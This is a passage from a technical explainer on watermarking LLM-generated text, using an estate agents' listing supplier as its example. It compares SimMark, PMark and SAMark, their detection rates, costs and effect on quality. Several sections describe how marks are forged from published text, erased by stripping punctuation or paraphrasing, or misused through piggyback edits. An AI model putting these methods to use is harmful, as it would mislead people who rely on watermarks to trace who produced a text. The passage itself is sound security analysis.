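Dao and colleagues' warning about bad keys also applies here. Property listings tend to follow a pattern, perhaps a general opening, then the rooms, then the location. If one customer's targets follow the typical rise and fall of the scores, ordinary listings will repeatedly match that customer. The company could check each key against a sample of human-written listings before assigning it.

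The company often doesn't need to test all its keys. If the listing appears on a particular agent's website, the company can test only that agent's key. The single-key false positive rate then applies, provided the company chose that key before seeing the results for the others.

### Forging another customer's mark

Someone could also cause a false accusation deliberately, by forging a user's mark. In the published version, Yu and colleagues say they don't claim "cryptographic unforgeability when keys are known", and they leave preventing forgery to later work. The preprint had a more ambitious design, in which anyone could run the detector with a public key derived by hashing the user's private key. But the targets also came from the public key, so anyone who could check a mark could produce one. In Fairoze and colleagues' signature scheme, by contrast, signing a new text requires the private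 key.

The watermark in the published design looks easy to forge without the key. A genuine ten-sentence listing has scores very close to its ten targets, and every text marked with that key uses the same targets. A rival agent who knows which helper model and features the company uses could score the listing's sentences, then choose sentences for a different text whose scores match. This takes one published listing and about as many candidates as the company generates. The company could make the attack harder by deriving each target from the preceding sentence as well as the key, but editing one sentence would then also change the next sentence's target.

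*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers who know how a watermark works but not its key. It did not cover SAEMark, but it did cover the two SemStamp schemes, which also select whole sentences. For these, the attacker learned from 200 marked texts which regions of meaning tended to follow which, then wrote new texts with the same pattern. The table shows how often detectors set to a 5% false positive rate accepted forgeries from the most successful attack on each scheme.

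| Scheme | Texts from OPT-1.3B | Texts from Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 96% | 97% |
| k-SemStamp | 97% | 99% |
| Green list, one previous token | 94% | 90% |
| Green list, several previous tokens | 5% | 7% |
| SynthID-Text | 6% | 9% |

When the same attacker aimed for a random pattern, the SemStamp detectors accepted at most 2% of the texts, so the attacker had learned the key's preferences. SynthID-Text is hard to forge because its preferences change with the last few tokens, and the same combination of tokens rarely recurs. This also makes it easy to erase by paraphrasing. A scheme that survives rewording must keep its preferences stable, which gives an attacker more chances to observe them.

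Removing all punctuation also completely erased both SemStamp watermarks, because the detector could no longer find the sentences. SAEMark needs sentence boundaries too, so it probably has the same weakness, though few people would publish a listing without punctuation.

Other attacks train a model to imitate the mark. *RLSpoofer* (2026) describes an attack that learns from a limited number of human texts paired with marked rewrites, without access to the detector or any details of the watermark. *DITTO* (2025) reports that a model trained on marked text can forge the watermarks of schemes that hash preceding tokens and of schemes that change how tokens are sampled. But Carmona and colleagues' version of this attack hardly did better than chance against SynthID-Text, a scheme of the second kind, even with 10,000 marked texts for training. *MarkSec* (2026) warns that studies of such attacks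 are hard to compare because they use different models, datasets and attack budgets.

An attacker may be able to misuse a mark without forging one. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) distinguishes forgery from "piggyback" attacks, in which the attacker alters a few words of a genuinely marked text or inserts something harmful. If a rival edits "three bedrooms" to "four bedrooms" in an agent's listing, the scores will hardly change, and the detector may still attribute the false claim to the agent's account.

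## Marks that survive rewriting: SimMark, PMark and SAMark, 2025 to 2026

An estate agent who asks a chatbot to rewrite a listing can remove its watermark without meaning to. Most of the marks described so far don't survive this, because the chatbot changes the words and may merge or move sentences. It usually keeps the meaning, so three schemes from 2025 and 2026 put the mark there.

Such a mark needs candidates that differ in meaning as well as in wording. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* measures this variation as semantic entropy:

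$$H = -\ln \Pr[d(X, X') \leq \varepsilon].$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent outputs for the same prompt, $d$ is the distance between their embeddings, and $\varepsilon$ is the distance below which two outputs count as having the same meaning. If half of all pairs are that close, the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats. Sixty-four candidate sentences that all say a flat has two bedrooms offer almost no choice of meaning, even though their wording may differ widely.

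### SimMark: how closely each sentence follows the last

*SimMark* (Dabiriaghdam and Wang, 2025) puts the mark in the similarity between neighbouring sentences. It embeds the previous sentence and a draft of the next one, and accepts the draft if the cosine of the two embeddings is between 0.68 and 0.76. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. A faithful paraphrase of both sentences moves each embedding only a little, so the cosine should stay about the same.

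The detector counts the pairs of neighbouring sentences whose cosine lies in the interval. A pair that misses by a distance $x$ gets partial credit of $e^{-250x}$, which falls quickly, to one half at a distance of 0.003 and to 8% at 0.01. The detector then compares the total with the share of human-written pairs that fall in the interval. Partial credit also raises the count for human text, so Dabiriaghdam and Wang set the threshold from a sample of it.

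On book summaries, SimMark needed 7.1 drafts per sentence, compared with 13.3 for k-SemStamp and 20.9 for SemStamp. After GPT-3.5 reworded news texts one sentence at a time, SimMark detected 59.7% of them at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than k-SemStamp's 55.5%. A version of SimMark that uses Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity detected 94.4% of book summaries after the same rewording, but only 51.6% of news texts.

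Huo and colleagues later got much worse results from the cosine version. On book summaries by OPT-1.3B, it detected 88.2% of unedited texts and 22.0% of paraphrased ones, whereas Dabiriaghdam and Wang had reported 98.8% and 62.5%. Huo and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed interval, which may contain few of the sentences a model would naturally write next. A company using SimMark would have to fit the interval to its own model and listings.

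SimMark also has no random key. It relies on keeping the interval and the embedding model's settings secret, including a short instruction that specifies what the model should represent. The estate agents' supplier therefore has no simple way to give each customer a separate mark. With no keys to average over, the scheme can't be distortion-free, and it pushes every reply towards the same moderate relatedness between sentences.

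### PMark: choosing half of the candidates

PMark, the scheme by Huo and colleagues, has a key and replaces fixed borders with one that depends on the candidates. In its simplest form, it chooses each sentence like this:

1. Ask the model for $N$ candidates, where $N$ is even.
2. Compute the cosine between each candidate's embedding and a secret direction.
3. Split the candidates at the median cosine into an upper and a lower half, settling ties at random.
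4. Look up the secret bit for this position in the text. A 1 selects the upper half and a 0 the lower half.
5. Publish a random candidate from the selected half.

Suppose four candidates could follow the sentence about the kitchen, with invented cosines. They are about the bedrooms (0.05), the gas hob (0.03), the utility room (0.01) and the station (−0.02). If the secret bit is 1, the company publishes either the bedroom sentence or the hob sentence, with equal probability. This rule always leaves two of the four to choose from, whereas SemStamp might have blocked them all.

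The proof that PMark is distortion-free takes only a few lines. Fix the $N$ candidates and consider any one of them, $x_i$. It lies in exactly one half. A random bit selects that half with probability $1/2$, and the final draw then picks $x_i$ with probability $2/N$, so

$$P(x_i \text{ is published}) = \frac12 \cdot \frac2N = \frac1N.$$

Averaged over keys, PMark therefore chooses each of the $N$ draws with probability $1/N$, so every sentence keeps the probability the model gave it, as in Bahri and Wieting's scheme. PMark counts two copies of a sentence as two candidates, so it doesn't need their exponent for duplicates.

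Each position has its own independent bit, so the result also holds for a whole reply. But with one key, the first bit is always the same, so every listing opens with a sentence from the same side of the median. Huo and colleagues leave this problem open.

### Several measures for each sentence

An unmarked sentence passes PMark's check half the time, so one check gives only 0.69 nats of evidence. To get more, PMark uses several secret directions at right angles to each other, which Huo and colleagues call channels. With 64 candidates and four channels, it keeps 32, then 16, then eight, then four, and outputs one of these at random. A candidate survives the four halvings with probability $1/16$ and is then chosen with probability $1/4$, so its overall chance is still $1/64$.

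Four checks supply 2.77 nats from the batch of candidates that the company has already paid for, but the limit on a single choice still applies, as it did for WaterMax. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* states this limit as a detection rate of at most $N$ times the false positive rate, where $N$ is the number of candidates. With 64 candidates and the strict false positive rate of 0.000025, a single sentence can be detected at most 0.16% of the time, whatever the number of channels.

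The extra checks matter most after paraphrasing. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the checks flips from pass to fail, a text with $T$ sentences and $b$ channels has an average $z$ of about

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\sqrt{bT}.$$

Suppose the embeddings of a sentence and its paraphrase have a cosine of 0.9, and the median is zero. Their projections onto a random direction fall on opposite sides of the median with probability $\arccos(0.9)/\pi$, or 14%. For twelve sentences, the average $z$ is 2.5 with one channel, and the detector would catch about half of the texts at a false positive rate of 1%. With four channels, the average $z$ rises to 4.9, and the detector would catch nearly all of them at the same rate.

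Huo and colleagues also prove a bound on how much paraphrasing can damage the mark, but it is too loose to be useful. Under the bound, a check can flip only if the original cosine was within $\sqrt{2d}$ of the median, where $d$ is one minus the cosine between the sentence and its paraphrase. In the example above, $\sqrt{2d}$ is 0.45. They found that nearly all cosines with the secret directions lie within 0.08 of zero, so the bound would allow nearly every check to flip.

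In one test, Mistral-7B wrote book summaries and GPT-3.5 reworded them one sentence at a time. At a 1% false positive rate, PMark detected 96.8% of the reworded summaries, compared with 76.0% for SemStamp and 35.8% for the green list. PMark had no such advantage over the green list when the attack instead deleted 15% of the words. It detected 98.2%, and the green list detected 99.8%.

### Finding the median again

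PMark's detector must determine which side of the median each sentence fell on, but the median depends on what the model might have written at that point. The detector therefore samples a new batch of candidates from the model at every sentence. The new median differs slightly from the original, so sentences that fall just on the wrong side get partial credit, as in SimMark.

Testing a listing is awkward for the estate agents' supplier because it takes about 1,070 generated tokens per sentence, or nearly 13,000 for a listing of twelve sentences. The supplier also needs the original prompt, which a listing found online doesn't include, and access to the same model. If the model's owner retires it, the supplier can no longer run the test.

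Huo and colleagues offer an "offline" version that avoids this by assuming the median is always zero. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the cosines are small, with a median close to zero. In the test with Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, this version still detected 94.4% of the summaries.

However, it is no longer distortion-free. If a share $p$ of the model's sentences lies above zero, forcing each side to appear half the time moves $|1-2p|/2$ of the total probability. Huo and colleagues consider the effect negligible because perplexity hardly changes. But the distortion depends on how far the median is from zero relative to the spread of the cosines, and that spread is also small. If two candidates for the same position typically have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, their shared subject shifts the median by about one standard deviation of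 the candidates' cosines. A shift of that size puts 84% of the candidates on one side of zero and moves 34% of the probability.

### SAMark: one rule for every sentence

PMark assigns its secret bits by position in the text, so merging or moving sentences misaligns them, as it does SAEMark's targets. Huo and colleagues tried deriving the bits from the meaning of the preceding three sentences instead. After GPT-3.5 rewrote whole passages, with permission to merge and reorder sentences, this version detected the watermark in 75% to 97% of texts, depending on the model and the type of text. The samples may have been small, since one pair of results, 88.46% and 96.15%, matches 23 and 25 texts out of 26.

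Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SAMark*, removed the dependence on position altogether. Jiahao Huo is the first author of both papers. SAMark uses one rule for all the sentences of a reply:

1. Derive two secret directions from the key. For each new reply, choose a side of each direction at random.
2. Ask for 64 candidates for the next sentence and discard those that repeat earlier text.
3. Keep only candidates on the chosen side of both directions. If the candidates are evenly spread, this is about a quarter of them.
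4. Score each remaining candidate by adding up $\tanh(30c)$ for the two directions, where $c$ is its cosine with the chosen side, and add a bonus for variety.
5. Pick one at random, with a strong preference for high scores.

$\tanh$ levels off at 1. A cosine of 0.01 scores 0.29, 0.036 scores 0.79 and 0.08 scores 0.98, so the rule favours candidates that are well clear of both borders over ones that are very far from one border and close to the other. SemStamp's border rule has the same purpose. In one test, selection with plain cosines gave a detection rate of 67.4% after a hard paraphrase, and adding $\tanh$ raised it to 93.2%.

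The detector has no record of which sides the software chose. For each direction, it adds up the cosines of all the sentences and infers the chosen side from the sign of the total. It then tests how strongly the individual sentences agree. Sums don't depend on order, so moving sentences around has no effect. Merging two sentences probably does little harm, because the merged sentence should lie on the same side as both originals.

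Guessing the sides from the text has a drawback, because unmarked sentences also tend to fall more on one side than the other. If a coin toss assigned each of twelve sentences to a side, the larger group would average 7.4 sentences, not six. Sentences about the same subject fall on the same side more often than coin tosses would. The usual table of $z$ values therefore doesn't apply, and the threshold has to be set from a sample of unmarked text.

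SAMark also seems especially vulnerable to bad keys, because every score depends on only two directions. If most sentences about rooms and gardens lie on the same side of both, unmarked listings will look marked.

SAMark's watermark is probably even easier to forge than SemStamp's, because SAMark uses the same rule to choose every sentence.

### Detection after a full rewrite

Huo and colleagues compared SAMark with earlier schemes in May 2026, using 500 book-summary prompts. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each text as a whole and was told to avoid the original's words and phrases. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate for texts by two public models, Mistral-Small-24B and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B.

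| Scheme | Mistral, unedited | Mistral, rewritten | Nemotron, unedited | Nemotron, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100.0% | 34.4% | 100.0% | 45.6% |
| Aaronson's rule | 99.8% | 17.2% | 99.8% | 16.2% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 10.4% | 99.8% | 15.6% |
| SemStamp | 96.0% | 39.8% | 97.0% | 34.5% |
| k-SemStamp | 98.6% | 43.1% | 97.6% | 37.1% |
| PMark | 98.0% | 57.5% | 96.6% | 28.3% |
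| SAMark | 98.0% | 88.1% | 98.8% | 90.2% |

SAMark led by a wide margin and was the only scheme to detect most of the rewritten texts from both models. On web text, it detected 76.8% and 72.9% after the same rewriting, again well ahead of the others. After translation into Chinese and back, it detected 87.1% of Mistral's book summaries, compared with 77.0% for PMark.

But this comparison comes from the SAMark paper itself, and PMark's results show how much such figures can depend on the set-up. PMark was second on Mistral's summaries but fell below the green list on Nemotron's. The PMark paper had reported at least 75% after whole-passage rewriting, using a different version of PMark, other models and a different paraphraser.

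The rewriting prompt also didn't ask for sentences to be reordered, the edit SAMark should withstand best, so the comparison is better evidence that SAMark survives rewording than that it survives reordering. With a simpler prompt, "Please rewrite the following text", PMark was at 51.5% on Mistral's summaries, slightly worse than with the supposedly harder prompt.

A separate team's paper, *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, tested k-SemStamp on 200-token continuations of web text by Llama-3.2-3B. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, k-SemStamp detected 81.9% of unedited texts, 24.1% after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them, and fewer than 1% after translation into German or French. Two schemes that adjust the logits according to the meaning of the preceding text detected over 60% after paraphrasing. A model's owner, who can adjust the logits, can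 therefore get fairly robust marks without generating extra candidate sentences.

The false positive rate is nominal because the team set its thresholds on unmarked text that nobody had paraphrased, and paraphrasing may change the scores of unmarked text too. The same reservation probably applies to the SAMark comparison. A company searching for its listings online will also find some that an agent wrote and a chatbot then polished, and a 1% false positive rate on untouched text doesn't guarantee 1% on these.

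### The cost of 64 candidates

Huo and colleagues also counted how many tokens each scheme generates for every token it publishes.

| Scheme | Sampled tokens per output token | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 1 | 0.91 |
| SynthID-Text | 1 | 0.81 |
| SAMark | 47.4 | 4.61 |
| PMark | 49.7 | 4.63 |
| SemStamp | 64.5 | 7.58 |
| k-SemStamp | 65.1 | 6.65 |

A 250-token listing would take almost 12,000 tokens with SAMark.

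The times make selection look faster than it is because the selection schemes ran on vLLM, software designed to serve many requests at once, while the token-level schemes ran on a slower general-purpose library. Yu and colleagues' speed comparison for SAEMark had the same flaw. In the tests reported in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, k-SemStamp took 57 seconds per text, compared with 3.8 seconds without a watermark.

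The number of tokens generated also depends on the settings. When Huo and colleagues adjusted the schemes to similar detection rates in the PMark paper, PMark generated 16 tokens per output token and SemStamp generated 99. An overview table in the SAMark paper lists PMark as needing 100 times as much computation as the green list, but the paper's detailed measurements give about 50 times.

Smaller batches may be enough if nobody rewrites the text. With only eight candidates and three channels, PMark detected 98% of texts, apparently without any editing. In a separate test of SAMark, increasing the candidates from 64 to 128 raised detection after the harder rewrite from 88.8% to 93.8%.

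### How selection makes text repeat itself

Selecting among candidates can produce bad text even though the model would naturally write each candidate. SAMark selects for the same region of meaning throughout a reply, so a sentence that scored well once will score well again if the model generates it a second time, which can make the reply repetitive.

Suppose each draw has a 2% chance of repeating an earlier sentence. This would rarely matter in ordinary writing, but among 64 candidates the chance of at least one repeat is 73%, and the repeated sentence has already been selected over other candidates before. After the repeat appears in the text, the model may become more likely to produce that sentence again.

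SAMark has four defences. It discards a candidate if at least 40% of its four-word sequences have already appeared, or if its embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with that of an earlier sentence. It also gives candidates one bonus for differing in meaning from earlier sentences and another for using new words. Huo and colleagues switched off all four and compared the results on Mistral's book summaries.

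| Measure | With the defences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated four-word sequences | 5.0% | 29.1% |
| Sentences that duplicate an earlier one | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| Judge preferred the marked text | 47.9% | 33.0% |
| Judge preferred the unmarked text | 45.2% | 59.0% |

Any three of the defences prevent most of the repetition. Switching off just one raised four-word repetition to between 7.3% and 8.7%. The defences barely reduced robustness here. The detection rate after the harder rewrite was 88.1% with them and 89.0% without.

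Repetition also has causes other than selection. PMark, which doesn't favour any sentence on average over keys, duplicated 4% of its sentences on Mistral and 15% on Nemotron. The green list duplicated fewer than 1% on either model, while Aaronson's rule, a token-level scheme, duplicated 10% and 17% respectively. A company that marks text by selection should measure repetition on its own model, because reading single sentences won't reveal it.

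### Conflicting verdicts on quality

Huo and colleagues conclude that SAMark achieves its robustness without reducing text quality. They had GPT-4.1-mini compare marked and unmarked texts in pairs, then rank the texts from all the schemes together, with lower numbers for better texts.

| Texts | Marked preferred | Unmarked preferred | SAMark's average rank | Unmarked text's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
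| Book summaries, Mistral | 47.9% | 45.2% | 5.14 | 5.76 |
| Book summaries, Nemotron | 34.2% | 46.0% | 5.75 | 5.06 |
| Web text, Mistral | 82.0% | 5.0% | 6.10 | 5.69 |
| Web text, Nemotron | 69.4% | 5.2% | 5.98 | 5.23 |

These results don't support such a general conclusion. SAMark ranked below unmarked text in three of the four settings. On web text, the judge preferred the marked version in most pairs but ranked it lower when it compared all the schemes at once, so at least one of the two comparison methods is a poor measure of quality.

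SAMark's wins may be due to its defences against repetition. The comparison is between filtered, watermarked text and unfiltered, unwatermarked text. Huo and colleagues would have had to filter both to isolate the watermark's effect. With a larger bonus for varied meaning, the judge preferred SAMark's text 60% of the time, which is a reason to use the filter but weak evidence about the watermark.

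PMark provides a rough check on the judge, because a distortion-free scheme should win and lose about equally often, at least on average over keys. PMark won 57.2% and lost 37.6% on Mistral's book summaries, but won 26.0% and lost 49.8% on Nemotron's. These gaps are too large to be chance over 500 pairs, so something other than the choice of a random candidate must have influenced the judge, perhaps the use of a single key or the way the software builds texts sentence by sentence. SAMark's lead of less than three points on Mistral's summaries means little when PMark's gaps exceed 19 points.

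In the separate test of k-SemStamp, the judge preferred marked text to unmarked text by a net 8.8 percentage points, even though k-SemStamp distorts the choice of subject. Such judges can show that a scheme doesn't ruin the prose, but they are less useful for detecting small harm.

### The limits of any mark

An attacker with enough time can remove the mark, however good these schemes become. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) proves this for watermarks in general, provided the attacker has two tools, which don't require the key. One judges whether a text still answers the prompt as well as the marked original. The other makes small random changes that preserve quality at least some of the time.

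The attacker changes the marked text slightly, keeps the result if the quality hasn't dropped, and repeats this many times. This is a random walk among good answers to the prompt. After enough steps, the probability of ending at any particular text depends on the prompt and the kind of changes, and hardly at all on where the walk began. Since neither the prompt nor the kind of changes depends on the key, the detector is no more likely to flag the final text than any other good answer.

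The proof assumes that an attacker can reach a wide range of other good answers by making small changes to the marked text, and can judge quality reliably. Under those conditions, the proof applies to SAMark as much as to the green list. SAMark's 88% detection rate was measured after a single rewrite by one model, so it doesn't show how often the mark would be detected after a hundred rounds of changes, or after an attack designed to alter what the sentences say.

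The theorem doesn't rule out marks that survive ordinary editing, since an agent who wants fresher wording won't run the long random walk it relies on. Marks placed in a text's meaning may also be harder to remove without damaging the text. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* argues that an attacker who sees only the output can't tell which parts the prompt required and which the model chose freely. Someone who copies a listing from a website has only the output and risks deleting a real feature of the house when removing the mark. But the agent who wrote the prompt knows which details the model added and can change only those.

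## Running selection through a commercial model service in 2026

Researchers tested most selection schemes by running public models on their own processors, where they could stop the model after any sentence and draw another 64 candidates. The estate agents' supplier can only send the kinds of request that its model service accepts. The newest commercial models reject some of the requests these schemes rely on, even though a scheme that needs only text should work with any service.

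### What the services accept

Schemes that choose one piece of text at a time, such as WaterMax, SAEMark and SAMark, need the model to continue a partly written reply. Once the supplier has chosen the first sentence of a listing, the candidates for the second must follow from it. A temperature setting also helps, because raising it makes the candidates differ more.

Anthropic calls continuation "prefill". According to its developer reference, if a request ends with the beginning of a reply, the model continues from there, but models without this feature return an error. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can reject both prefill and temperature settings in code written for Haiku 4.5, according to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). An older Anthropic guide also rules out prefill when a model uses extended thinking, which is reasoning written before the reply. Claude Opus 5.5 and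 Claude Fable 5.2 always think, so the supplier shouldn't count on continuation with either. Anthropic's interface has traditionally returned one reply per request and no token probabilities, so 50 candidates take 50 requests.

OpenAI's settings vary by model, and its *Create chat completion* warns that newer reasoning models in particular may not support all of them. In the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user's table shows that reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepted a temperature with reasoning switched off. For GPT-6 Astra, the reseller APIYI tells customers to remove the temperature from their requests. Another reseller, EvoLink, notes that support for token probabilities also varies within the GPT-6 series. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface could return several replies to one prompt, but the newer Responses interface,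 which OpenAI recommends for new projects, lacks that setting.

In 2025, Google's Gemini API had settings for the number of candidates, the temperature and token probabilities, but not every model accepted all of them. The supplier would have to send test requests to its chosen model to find out which settings work.

The lack of continuation is a more serious problem than the lack of a temperature setting, since the model still samples at its default temperature. The supplier could get continuation by switching to a model with public weights, but if it runs that model itself, it has the logits and can use a token-level watermark, which needs less compute. Selection makes sense for such a model only if another firm hosts it and offers continuation but not logits.

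### When only whole replies are available

If the service can't continue a partly written response, the supplier can put the text chosen so far into a new prompt and ask for the next sentence. The model may restart the listing, add an introductory remark or end too early, so the software has to filter its replies. A distortion-free scheme would still preserve the probabilities of each reply to these new prompts, but the finished listing may not have the same probability as it would if the model had written it in a single response.

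Choosing among complete replies requires only repeated requests and works with models that reason before answering, but it allows only one choice per text. If the supplier generates 50 listings, the best one has about a 40% chance of passing a watermark test with a 1% false positive rate. With ten listings, the chance is under 10%.

The supplier can raise the detection rate considerably if its listings have fixed parts. Suppose it requests ten listings, each with five paragraphs on the same five subjects, and uses the key to choose each paragraph separately. This costs the same as choosing among ten complete listings, but WaterMax's formula gives a detection rate of over 99%, provided the ten versions of each paragraph have unrelated scores. At the strict threshold of 0.000025, the rate is about 25%.

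The chosen paragraphs may not fit together, because the model wrote each one for a different listing. For example, the opening may mention the walled garden, and the garden paragraph may then introduce it again. The supplier could reduce this problem by giving the model a stricter plan for each paragraph, but that also makes the candidates more alike.

### What 50 candidates cost

At an illustrative price of 10 dollars per million output tokens, a 500-token reply costs half a cent. Generating 50 tokens for every token published, roughly what PMark and SAMark did in tests, raises this to 25 cents. At the current price of Claude Fable 5.2, 40 dollars per million, the reply costs 2 cents without selection and 1 dollar with it. With GPT-6 Astra, which APIYI lists at 50 dollars per million, it costs 2.5 cents without selection and 1.25 dollars with it.

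Input may cost more than output, because every request includes the prompt. Fable 5.2 charges 2 dollars per million input tokens, a fifth of its output price. Suppose the supplier's prompt has 2,000 tokens of instructions and property details, and the listing has 20 sentences of 25 tokens each. Choosing each sentence from 50 candidates takes 1,000 requests. Each request contains the prompt and the text so far, so together they use 2.2 million input tokens.

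Services charge less for input that they have recently processed and stored in a cache. In October, Anthropic cut this price for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 10 cents per million tokens, a twentieth of its ordinary input price. Where the table mentions a cache, its figures include this discount but not the charge for storing the input. Services bill hidden reasoning as output, as EvoLink notes for the GPT-6 series, so the last column adds 200 tokens of it per request.

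| Method | Input | Output | Total | Extra for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reply | 0.4 cents | 0.5 cents | 0.9 cents | 0.2 cents |
| 50 complete replies | 20 cents | 25 cents | 45 cents | 10 cents |
| 50 candidates per sentence, one per request | $4.48 | 25 cents | $4.73 | $2.00 |
| The same, with all input cached | 22 cents | 25 cents | 47 cents | $2.00 |
| 50 candidates per sentence, all in one reply | 9 cents | 25 cents | 34 cents | 4 cents |

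Sentence-by-sentence selection without a cache therefore costs about 500 times as much as an ordinary reply, even though it generates only 50 times as much text. Reasoning is expensive because the model may reason before each of 1,000 candidate sentences. The supplier can't turn reasoning off on Opus 5.5, but it can lower the effort setting, which controls how deeply the model reasons.

Assuming full caching is also optimistic, because fifty requests sent at the same moment may all arrive before the service has stored the prompt. Dang and colleagues reached a cache hit rate of 96.8% with SWIFT, but they controlled the server and gave all their marking requests the same long instructions.

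The supplier could save money by asking for 50 versions of a sentence in a single reply, because it would pay for the prompt and the reasoning only once per sentence. But each version would depend on the earlier ones, so the proofs that Bahri and Wieting's scheme and PMark are distortion-free, which require independent draws, wouldn't apply. A simpler way to save is to use eight candidates per sentence instead of 50, which cuts the cost of the output from 25 cents to 4.

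### Waiting for the slowest candidate

The supplier can request all the candidates for one sentence in parallel, but it must choose one before requesting candidates for the next. A 20-sentence listing therefore takes 20 rounds, and each round lasts as long as its slowest request.

If 95% of requests take one second and the rest take three, the chance that all 50 candidates arrive within a second is 8%, so most rounds take three seconds and the whole listing takes nearly a minute. Stopping the wait after one second would tend to exclude longer sentences and those that needed more reasoning, which would bias the text. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 generates output up to 2.5 times as quickly but doubles the price.

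Chatbot users are accustomed to streaming, where text appears as the model writes it. A scheme that selects one sentence at a time can show each sentence once the software has chosen it, so the text arrives in steps. Selecting among complete replies means the user sees nothing until the last candidate is finished. A selection scheme can't work ahead as SWIFT does, because the next sentence depends on which candidate is chosen.

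For property listings, a minute's wait may not matter. It would be unacceptable in a chat.

### How much repeated answers differ

Chang and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions lowers its entropy. To measure how similar complete answers are, Nemecek and colleagues had instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B answer each of 500 open-ended questions twice without a watermark, changing only the random seed. The embeddings of the two answers had an average similarity of 0.945 for Gemma and 0.928 for Llama, where 1 means identical.

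Such similarity is a serious problem for schemes that choose by meaning. A random plane through the origin separates two embeddings only 11% of the time if their cosine similarity is 0.945 and 12% if it is 0.928, compared with 50% for unrelated embeddings. If the supplier applied SAMark's rule to complete replies, all 64 candidates would often lie on the same side of a secret direction, and in half of those cases it would be the wrong side.

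Schemes that hash short runs of tokens are less affected, because two answers can make the same points in different words. Candidates for a single sentence may also vary more in meaning than complete answers do, since the next sentence could make any of several points. Nemecek and colleagues didn't measure this, and both of their models are much smaller and older than current commercial ones. The supplier should therefore measure the variety of its own candidates before choosing a scheme.

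Short factual replies leave the fewest distinct candidates to choose from. If an agent asks the tool for a property's council tax band, and the model has three equally likely ways to word the answer, the best of the three scores reaches 0.99 only 3% of the time. The supplier can't detect more than 3% of such replies at a 1% false positive rate, even if it pays for a thousand samples. Token-level watermarks have the same weakness. Rijo reported that OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology, but did substantially worse on mathematics.

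Code gives the supplier few choices because programs are often short. Fewer than 1% of the Gemma programs in Nemecek and colleagues' tests reached 200 tokens. A one-function program allows only one choice, so even ten completely different drafts give a detection rate below 10% at 1% false positives. SAEMark, which chooses whole functions, detected only half of its marked programs.

Selection has one advantage for code. The software can test every candidate and use the key to choose only among those that pass. Token-level watermarks act before there is a program to test. One of them, SynthID-Text, lowered the share of Llama's programs that passed from 63.8% to 60.7%, though it had no measurable effect on Gemma's.

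### Selecting from text that already carries a mark

Many of the candidates the supplier buys will already contain the provider's watermark. Anthropic watermarks text from all supported Claude models worldwide, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Text from the Gemini API also carries Google's SynthID watermark, according to a correction in the Google developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* OpenAI's API customers can turn on its watermark, textGrain, for some models.

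Choosing among complete replies leaves the provider's watermark intact, because the supplier publishes one reply unchanged. Building a listing from separate requests weakens the watermark slightly. If the provider hashes the last four tokens, as Google's published version of SynthID-Text does, the watermark on the first four tokens of each reply depends on text that isn't in the finished listing, so it can't be detected there. If each reply is a 25-token sentence, this removes the signal from 16% of the tokens.

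The supplier's own mark depends on how much randomness the provider's watermark leaves. Under Aaronson's rule with one fixed key, the same prompt always gives the same reply, so the supplier would pay for 50 copies of it. SynthID-Text leaves some chance in each draw. OpenAI's textGrain sets an explicit limit on how much randomness the key may remove, as explained by Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. It works roughly as follows:

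1. Use the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into groups and give the groups random scores.
2. Shift probability towards high-scoring groups, but let the key remove at most a share $\beta$ of the entropy.
3. Draw a group at random from the shifted probabilities, then draw a token from that group in proportion to the model's original probabilities.

Each token's probability, averaged over keys, equals its original probability. With $\beta$ at one half, a 25-token sentence with one bit of entropy per token would keep at least 12.5 bits of entropy on average. That is as much as a choice among almost 6,000 equally likely sentences, which is plenty for selection.

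The drawback of textGrain's design is weaker detection. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that editing and predictable text make textGrain undetectable sooner than Aaronson's rule. In one example, a 1,000-token text contains only about ten tokens that aren't the model's first choice. As texts of this kind get longer and more predictable, no test can detect textGrain. A randomised version of Aaronson's rule that leaves the same amount of entropy stays detectable, so the weakness comes from textGrain's construction rather than from the randomness it leaves. These results concern very long texts and don't predict detection rates for a single listing.

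The temperature setting can also cause the two marks to interfere. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a temperature, but Anthropic warns that the model's text may not carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature. A supplier that raises it to get more varied candidates could lose the provider's mark.

A provider's fixed key also makes some phrases more common in all the text its model generates. If one of these phrases scores high under the supplier's key, ordinary Claude text will look slightly marked. The supplier should therefore include unselected text from the same model when it checks its key for false positives.

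### Who can check a mark

The supplier can check its own mark at any time because it has the key, but the provider's mark is harder to check. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers, and for selected businesses that must verify their own Claude output. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, anyone can check images and audio for OpenAI's marks, but only approved organisations can check text. OpenAI also tells users not to infer from a result which account or person created the content. Neither detector would identify which of the supplier's customers produced a listing, so the supplier would still need its own mark for that.

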